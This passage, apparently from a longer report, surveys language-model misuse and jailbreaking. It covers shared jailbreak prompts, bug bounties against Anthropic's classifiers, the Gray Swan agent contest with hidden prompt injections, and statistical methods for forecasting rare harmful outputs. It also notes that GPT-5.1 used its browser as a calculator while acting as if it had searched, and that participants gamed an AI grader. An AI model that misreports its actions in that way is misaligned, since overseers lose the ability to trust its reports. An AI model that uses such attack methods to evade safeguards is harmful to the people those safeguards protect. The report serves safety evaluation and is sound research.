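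### How much the record can support

Journalists, players and Latitude all described what happened in AI Dungeon, so outsiders can compare their accounts. Almost all the evidence about GPT-3's other misuse comes from OpenAI itself. *Lessons learned* was written by eight OpenAI employees describing their own employer's safeguards. It does not mention AI Dungeon, though a footnote says that erotic content turned out to be correlated with misuse.

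"Hundreds of actors" is also hard to interpret without a total. Three hundred actors would be 1% of 30,000 developers, but a far smaller share of everyone who used GPT-3 through products built by OpenAI's customers, since AI Dungeon alone attracted more than 20,000 players a day. OpenAI did not say which group it was counting, how many actors fell into each category, or how long they had been active before it noticed them.

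The mix of cases may also be misleading. Suppose 100 spammers and 100 propagandists use a model, and the provider catches 80% of the spammers but only 10% of the propagandists, who work more carefully. The provider will see eight times as many spammers as propagandists, even though the groups are the same size. But OpenAI began with systems designed to detect political content, which should have made propaganda easier to catch, and its review of applications probably discouraged some propagandists. OpenAI's account is good evidence that its forecast was too narrow, which even a few hundred cases can show. It is much weaker evidence that disinformation was rare, and OpenAI did not claim that it was.

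OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It has still not published a breakdown of GPT-3's misuse. *Best practices for deploying language models*, OpenAI's joint guidance with other developers, recommends that companies publicly disclose the lessons they learn about misuse, but a company can do that without publishing any numbers.

Since February 2024 OpenAI has published regular threat reports, which mostly describe selected cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported by October 2025. That total includes only the operations OpenAI chose to report, and a network may have a few accounts or many. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes more cases, including one in which accounts used invented personas to encourage an influencer's criticism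 of the United States. These reports describe individual operations in far more detail than OpenAI did in 2022, but they don't show how common each kind of misuse is or what share of it OpenAI catches.

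## Public jailbreaking: shared prompts, bug bounties and open contests

OpenAI had to search for most of the people who misused GPT-3, but many jailbreakers work in public. They try variations on a prompt, post the ones that work, and adapt what others post, while the provider patches the weaknesses it sees. AI companies and governments also pay people to attack systems under agreed rules.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in March 2016, was an early target of crowd misuse. Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it, and users soon found that it would repeat whatever they told it to. CNN (2016) reported that it was praising Hitler within a day. Microsoft suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours, according to the AI Incident Database, but by then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft said it had prepared for many types of abuse, and blamed a "coordinated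 attack".

### Shared prompts in 2022 and 2023

Users were more persistent with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Their sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way.

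Most of the people who posted these jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 79% shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts continued posting for more than 100 days and shared about nine prompts each. If none of those prompts overlapped, these 3.5% of the accounts supplied about 18% of the collection. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, and soon moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

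To see how prompts spread, Shen and colleagues grouped those with similar wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. These figures measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt, which may differ from how long any version worked. The researchers suggest that people copied and adapted the prompts that worked, while the others soon disappeared.

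Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average, so a provider that read the forums could have had about three weeks' warning. But one family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection, so public forums may give a provider the least warning about the most careful users.

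The researchers then tested 55 prompts from the 11 large families on questions about 13 kinds of content that OpenAI's rules prohibited. On GPT-3.5, the prompts worked 69% of the time on average, and the best one worked 99.8%. Five succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. But the prohibited content included legal opinions and political lobbying as well as malware, and five of the six models tested answered 41% to 60% of the questions without a jailbreak. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily people could break OpenAI's rules than of how much harm they could do.

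OpenAI responded, and on the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised that to 86%. People who share jailbreaks already alter prompts, so a patch that blocks only the known versions will not work for long.

### Automated searches

Software can now do much of the work of trying variations. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of automated attack against three Anthropic models. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of attempts, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that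 tests advanced models, announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. (A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.)

Providers use automation too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, introduces a fix and tests again. It also keeps old jailbreaks to test later models, including GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but given the 2023 results, it may not extend to attacks nobody has tried yet.

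### Anthropic's bounty and its public demonstration

Anthropic has tested a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers with both a selected group and the public. The classifiers check what a user sends to a model and what the model writes back, and block either if it looks harmful. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of permitted and prohibited content (the "constitution").

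Both tests asked participants to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to every question on a list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test, a bug bounty in which Anthropic paid invited participants for what they found. The second was open to anyone, and its results appear in an update to Anthropic's announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

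| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days, 3–10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Attempts | 113 submitted reports | More than 300,000 chat interactions |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
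| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the borderline |

The bounty and the demonstration tested different systems, so we can't conclude that the larger crowd found what the smaller one had missed. The bounty tested a prototype that refused about 44% of the ordinary requests people send to Claude, which would make it useless as a product. Before the demonstration, Anthropic reworked the classifiers so that they added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The more permissive system may well have been easier to break.

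A later bounty supports this explanation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used much the same testing procedure on classifiers of the original design, but set them to refuse far less, which made the system permissive enough to be practical. After 27 hours of work on average, participants found four universal jailbreaks, which got the model to answer every question in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

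The two groups also put in similar effort. The demonstration had nearly twice as many people but probably fewer hours. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is consistent with a true rate as high as about one per 1,600 hours. The demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours was well below that limit, so results of zero and one would not have been strange even if the two systems had been equally strong. We therefore can't tell from these tests how much crowd size matters.

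Anthropic's public demonstration shows how much a result can depend on when the test stops. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. If Anthropic had planned a five-day event, it would have announced that the system had resisted everyone. Participants may have needed the time to learn from the grader, and Anthropic did not announce cash prizes until 5 February. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses those people found.

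#### Whether partial jailbreaks should count

Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. In nine reports to the bounty, such jailbreaks got answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

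Anthropic's reason for the higher bar is that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help at nearly every step. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

This is persuasive when an attacker depends on the model for everything, but less so when the attacker already knows most of the process and needs help with only two or three steps, or can find the missing answers elsewhere. Success on one step is also unlikely to be independent of success on the others, because a method that works on one question often works on similar ones. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers with some expertise, who are also the most likely to succeed with partial help.

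#### Attacks on the grader

Participants in the bounty also found ways to exploit the scoring. An AI grader gave points for details that an unguarded model would typically include. Some participants gained points by getting very long answers, others by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless. The researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error in the deployment, not a weakness in the classifier. The error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, and a real attacker could have used it too.

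#### Newer versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system. They counted high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Rate per million queries | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
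| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production version also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial, so this robustness did not depend on refusing many ordinary requests.

The improvement is less certain than the rates suggest, because the counts are small. At the original system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If discoveries are independent, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing one or none at that rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

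The third system shows the risk of relying on any single contest. Participants in the bounty made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The Gray Swan contest on agents

Agents give attackers more targets than chatbots do, because agents can send messages, open files or buy things. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people tried to make agents break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan and the institute, reports the results.

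Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models. The agents' tools were simulated, so successful attacks did no damage. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model eventually failed on every kind of behaviour the organisers had targeted.

Some attacks came directly from the user, while others hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email. The direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and the hidden ones in 27.1%. Hidden attacks are especially worrying for ordinary users, since they can make an agent act against a person who has done nothing wrong.

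Many successful attacks also worked on other models. The researchers tried 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Most models failed on nearly all of the targeted behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. A crowd that breaks one company's product may therefore need little more work to break another's, even if the second company has never run a contest or seen an attack.

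The comparison between models is rougher. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after contestants had been practising on the other models for weeks, and the researchers note that this may have inflated its failure rate.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

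Part of the fortyfold difference between the two systems reflects what the public had already discovered. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the first system, but had to invent a new jailbreak to break the second. The second system is still a real improvement in safety, because an amateur who could search the internet might have broken the first but would probably have failed to break the second.

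The gain is also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In data from the Gray Swan contest, it found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

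The 2026 figures do not continue the rise from minutes to hours. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final fix. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These times are not directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse, because cyber requests, which many people have legitimate reasons to make, are probably harder to police.

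*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for four leading models differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for far less.

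The institute had broken GPT-5.6 within hours. FAR.AI's later results may differ because OpenAI had by then fixed the specific jailbreaks reported before the launch, and because the institute's experts may be better attackers than FAR.AI's tests could represent. The institute expected more red-teaming to uncover similar methods. The capable model that is easiest to break may matter most for the public, since anyone who wants help with an attack can choose it.

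### Contests as a substitute for release

People who successfully misuse a model have no reason to report it, a problem OpenAI never solved with GPT-2. A contest solves it by offering prizes for disclosing jailbreaks, and the organiser records every attempt, whether or not anyone reports it. Researchers can also use the failed attempts to estimate how often rarer successes would occur.

Contests also attract people whom a company might not think to hire. Anthropic's bounty drew professors, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers. But the $95,000 Anthropic paid comes to only about $20 per estimated hour, and most participants presumably earned much less than the few who did well. Someone with a very good jailbreak might prefer to sell it elsewhere or keep it. Participants also qualified for payment once the answers they got from the model had half the detail of an unguarded model's,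 so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack.

The more serious limitation is that contestants pursue goals that someone else chose. Anthropic wrote the questions for its two tests, and Gray Swan's organisers wrote all 44 scenarios. Participants found very ingenious ways to reach those goals, so contests are a good way to discover new techniques. But OpenAI would never have learned from a contest about chemical weapons that people were using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products, however many people entered.

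This limitation is hard to remove, because the organiser has to judge thousands of entries quickly and consistently. Anthropic's graders did so by comparing each answer with one from an unguarded model, which is possible only if the question is known in advance. An organiser could instead offer a prize for the most harmful use that nobody had anticipated. Human judges would then have to decide whether each idea was new and workable, and how much damage it could do. Far fewer entries would be comparable, and many would be alarming but impractical.

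After release, users choose their own goals, and some share what they find. In May 2025, when Anthropic opened a new invitation-only bounty for Claude Opus 4, it also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public forums. These reports bring in techniques from outside the bounty, but Anthropic asked only for jailbreaks that reveal information related to biological threats.

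## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A contest or red-team exercise shows which attempts worked and which failed. Even if every attempt failed, by the rule of three many could still succeed once millions of people have access. In February 2025 Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to learn more from the failures. Some failed attempts come much closer to working than others, and a developer who measures how close each one came can estimate how well the best attempt would work in a set a hundred or a thousand times larger.

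### How close a query comes to failure

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can measure p directly by sending the query many times and counting the harmful answers. Ten harmful answers in 1,000 give an estimate of 1%, but a tester who sent that query only once would very probably have recorded a refusal.

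Most queries have a tiny p, but a few have a much larger one, and those few often account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore study the value of p that only the top 1/n of queries reach. If this threshold is 9% for n = 1,000, then one query in 1,000 has a p of at least 9%. A set of 1,000 queries should contain about one such query, so the threshold is also an estimate of the highest p in the set.

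They use it to forecast three measures of risk.

| Measure | Definition | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest p among n queries | How well the best attempt works |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level, such as 50% | How common reliable attempts are |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | The chance that at least one of n queries, each sent once, gets a harmful answer |

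Worst-query risk matters most when people copy a method that works. Aggregate risk matters most when one harmful answer could do serious damage, and it can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed, because small chances add up over many queries.

### Deriving the forecast

The method first converts each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. For a p of 1%, log p is about −4.6, and so ψ is −log 4.6, or about −1.5. As p goes from 0 to 1, the score goes from minus infinity to plus infinity. A forecaster can therefore extend a straight line along this scale without ever arriving at a probability above 1.

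Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The central assumption about shape is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution, whatever distribution the sample comes from. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β) and μ and β set the location and spread. When x is large, ε is small and the chance is almost equal to ε. Its logarithm is then approximately −x/β + μ/β, a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

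The theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with the regular way models improve during training, but they offer the analogy as intuition, not proof. A developer therefore has to check the line against data.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast then follows from the definition of the threshold. Exactly 1/n of queries score above the top-1/n threshold, so S = 1/n there, and

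log(1/n) = aψ + b

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b in the last line, which appears to be a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method further in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and give the version derived here. The score ψ converts back to a probability through p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the top-1/100 query scores −1.5 and the top-1/1,000 query scores −0.9. The tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.6 to the score, and if the trend is a straight line, each further tenfold increase will add another 0.6.

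| Queries (n) | Score of the top-1/n query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −1.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −0.9 | 9% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.3 | 26% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.3 | 48% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 0.9 | 67% |

The best query in the test succeeds less than one time in ten, but the best of 100,000 should succeed almost half the time. The same line gives the behaviour frequency. A p of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, and about one query in 129,000 should score at least that high.

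The example also confirms the sign of b in the formula. With a at about −3.84 and b at about −10.36, the formula gives 0.3 for 100,000 queries, which matches the table. With the sign of b reversed, it would give 5.7, which corresponds to a probability above 99%, and it would not reproduce the two measured scores.

Small differences in the test noticeably change the forecast. If the top-1/1,000 score had been −1.0 (a p of about 7%), each step would have been 0.5, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 37% instead of 48%. Only ten queries determine the line, and another test of the same size would have drawn different ones.

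### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the key fact, because a real attacker would not know it. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

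Sending every query thousands of times would have taken too much computation, so most of the experiments used the model's word probabilities to compute the chance of one particular harmful sentence, or of the most informative word in it. This method takes a single calculation per query, but it understates the danger because a model can convey the same fact in many sentences.

As a baseline, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test and used it to estimate the extremes (the log-normal method). Unlike the tail-line method, this lets ordinary queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

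| | Tail line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Error in behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error in aggregate risk (tests of 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The tail line was more accurate than the baseline on every measure, most of all on behaviour frequency, where the baseline was typically wrong by a factor of several thousand. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude still means being off by a factor of about 50.

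Jones and colleagues also found that 72% of forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the truth, across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model. (The baseline's share of low forecasts is also 72%, but this is a coincidence.) For misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. The 86% figure, which they chose for Anthropic's public summary, describes a fairly large test and a hundredfold extrapolation, while the 72% figure includes tests of only 100 queries, which gave worse forecasts.

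If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 on average. Many of these probably involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02. A forecast of one in a trillion when the truth is one in 100 million is wrong by four orders of magnitude, yet in both cases the query practically never works.

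Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they encourage a developer to release. The tail line produced fewer of them than an unbiased method would. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to the fitting procedure, which treats the highest-scoring query in a test of m queries as a one-in-(m + 1) case, though it is typically somewhat rarer. The fitted line therefore climbs too fast. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test is the right one for a deployment 460 times the size of the test. The error is on the safe side, but its size depends on the shape of the tail and the length of the extrapolation, so a developer can't treat it as a known safety margin.

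A smaller experiment came closer to real jailbreaking. The researchers sent 10,000 queries per substance to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled 100 to 500 answers to each, and counted how many contained the key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest p in the test would remain the highest. When no test query reached a p of 50% but a later one did, the forecast correctly warned of this 75% of the time.

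The forecasts can also help red-teamers decide whether to spend their budget on many attacks written by a cheap model or fewer, better attacks written by an expensive one. Based on a small sample of each, the forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

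None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. The paper suggests that reaching billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, but that seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with each one.

### Measuring rare answers with an unsafe copy

The forecast is only as accurate as its values of p, and measuring a small p by repetition is slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first compared testing one answer per question with testing many. Five open-weight models were each asked 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the questions got a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 answers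 per question, between 17.9% and 99.5% got at least one. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

Some of that rise could come from errors by the AI judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of the questions. The judge must have made false alarms less often than this on the model with the lowest share of questions with a flagged answer, 17.9%, but they may be more common with other models. The number of questions with at least one flagged answer is therefore a less reliable measure than the estimated p for each question.

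To estimate p with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. It works in four steps:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal.
2. Sample answers from the unsafe version, which produces harmful ones far more often.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight, equal to the original model's chance of writing exactly that answer divided by the unsafe version's chance.
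4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, harmless ones included.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives one once in ten. If their harmful answers are otherwise alike, each harmful answer from the unsafe version gets a weight of 1/1,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version contains about 50 harmful ones, with a total weight of 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives one in 10,000, the original model's rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful answers.

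The two versions must not differ too much. If the unsafe version writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few rare answers dominate the total. The researchers therefore searched for the degree of weakening that gave the steadiest estimates, and sometimes had the original model take over after the first few words of an answer. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

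This requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has and an outside tester of a hosted model usually doesn't. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that producing many severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid building an unsafe version of the model by sampling only from the original. They keep shifting their sampling towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in a failure.

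#### From known questions to unseen wordings

A more efficient way to measure p let Angell and colleagues study how much wording affects it. They asked another model, Grok 3, for 25 ordinary paraphrases of each question. It declined four, which left 309 questions and 7,725 paraphrases. Rewording a question without any attempt to deceive could change p by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective of the 25 paraphrases. A tester who tries one phrasing and gets a refusal learns little about the other phrasings users will try.

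The researchers then put 30% of the paraphrases into a test set and used it to forecast the other 70%, without fitting a line. If F is the share of test queries whose p is at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of test queries have a p above 20%, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries does too is about 63%. These forecasts matched the measured values well.

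The result is narrower than "unseen queries" may suggest, because practically every new query was a rewording of a question that the researchers had already measured in several other forms. When 25 paraphrases of a question are split at random, the test set ends up with none of them only about once in 7,500 times. The formula also can't forecast above the highest p in the test. If no test query exceeds the chosen level, F is 1, and the forecast is zero however large n becomes. The tail line is meant to handle that case. The two papers fit together well, since Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences mainly because sampling took a lot of computation, and importance sampling reduces it.

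### When users send a different kind of query

Both papers assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so that deployment differs from the test only in having more queries. This was true in the main experiment by Jones and colleagues because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Their results are therefore evidence about extrapolating to a larger number of queries, but not about what happens when the queries change, as their paper explicitly states.

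The assumption is reasonable for one sort of misuse. If thousands of people ask for the same forbidden information in slightly different words, or an attacker runs a program that generates many variants of a known trick, a sample of those attempts resembles the rest, so the developer can test 1,000 of them and forecast how well the most successful of 100,000 would do. Even here, the simulated attackers wrote every query independently, whereas real attackers learn from refusals.

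A new technique breaks the assumption. Suppose that a fraction f of the queries in use belong to some unusually effective kind. The chance that a test of m queries contains none of them, while a deployment of n contains at least one, is

(1 − f)^m × [1 − (1 − f)^n].

If f is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries will contain no queries of that kind about 90% of the time, but a million queries after release will almost certainly include some. When the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the other queries, and its forecast can be far too low. If nobody has invented the technique by the time of the test, a larger test won't help.

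Schwarzer and Niekum tried forecasting rare failures in a small model instructed never to reveal a password. They built the forecast from the mildest family of prompts and checked it against four stronger families. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. The typical error was 3.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.8 when the test and deployment sets had the same mixture of prompts.

Forecasts can be too low even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In another experiment, both sets were drawn at random from one collection of real user prompts that moderators' tools had marked as toxic, and the forecasts were for the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The behaviour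 was mild and the tests contained only 44 prompts, so these ratios may not carry over to larger tests. In a related analysis of one small model, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but slightly too high with 5,000. Still, real prompts vary much more than queries that one model writes from one set of instructions, and a small sample can easily miss the worst kind.

Test queries that resemble real ones overall don't guarantee an accurate forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of queries can be as similar as you like by two standard measures of difference and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart, provided the deployment is large enough. This is because a handful of queries in a billion barely affects an overall comparison but can determine the worst case.

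Better statistics can't fill this gap. If a model's scores on common queries carry no information about its scores on a rare kind, no formula based only on the common scores can predict the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its highest scores fall closer to the line. In two artificial tasks with small models, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and 60. This training requires examples of the rare kind, so it too helps only with dangers that somebody has already thought of.

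A new goal is a more basic problem than a new technique, because a tester can't compute the elicitation probability of a behaviour until someone has specified that behaviour. OpenAI could have forecast how often GPT-3 would write political disinformation, but not how often it would join in the racist role-play that nobody had thought to score. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how likely rare events are, which a tail forecast does, from exploring what they look like.

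### What a beta test adds

Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from real users' queries, taken from past usage or a small beta test. Real users supply phrasings and situations that a developer's query-writing model would not, which improves the forecast for known behaviours. Their queries also give reviewers a chance to notice a goal that nobody had listed. Once reviewers have described that goal, they can measure its p for each query and forecast it like any other.

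A larger beta can reveal rarer kinds of query. A beta with 100,000 queries should contain about ten of a kind that makes up one in every 10,000 queries. If those ten are also the most dangerous in the beta, they are just enough to supply the ten points for the line. The same beta would almost certainly miss a kind that makes up one in every ten million.

OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations provides some evidence about how well past use represents future use. Williams and colleagues separated the errors caused by using an older model's conversations from those caused by imperfect simulation. For GPT-5.4, a perfect simulation would still have left errors as large as a factor of about 2.5. Ordinary use apparently changed little between one model and the next, at least in ways that affected the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked.

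Replaying conversations can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. In a retrospective test, an automated review of replayed conversations found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. Predicting how often it would happen was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2.

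People who misuse a model are likely to be less predictable than this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks can make catastrophic failures much more common in use than in testing, and jailbreaks change from month to month. OpenAI's sample also left out temporary chats, API traffic, business accounts and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. Somebody planning a crime has good reason to be in one of those groups. A beta test has a similar bias if its participants had to apply and give their names. Even a perfectly representative beta test covers only the weeks it ran, a limitation Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

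They propose continuing the measurement after release by tracking the highest p in live traffic and using the line to estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. This would fit well with staged release. In the invented example, a developer willing to accept a worst-query risk of 30% could open a stage of 10,000 queries but not one of 100,000, and could refit the line with the new data before deciding on the next stage. A wrong forecast would also be useful, because several queries scoring far above the line would most likely mean that users had found a technique missing from the test, and the developer could read those queries to identify it.

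## Combining safe models and ordinary tools

The forecasts in the last section start from queries that have some chance of getting a harmful answer, but a person can also misuse a model without getting one. Many harmful tasks combine a hard, harmless part with an easy, harmful one. For example, someone who wants to plant a security flaw in a program first needs a working program. Writing it is the hard part, and any capable model will help with that. Adding the flaw takes less skill, so a weaker model that rarely refuses may manage it.

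A strong model that refuses to write flawed code and a weak model that can't write the program both look safe when tested alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured what happens when one person uses both.

### The threat model

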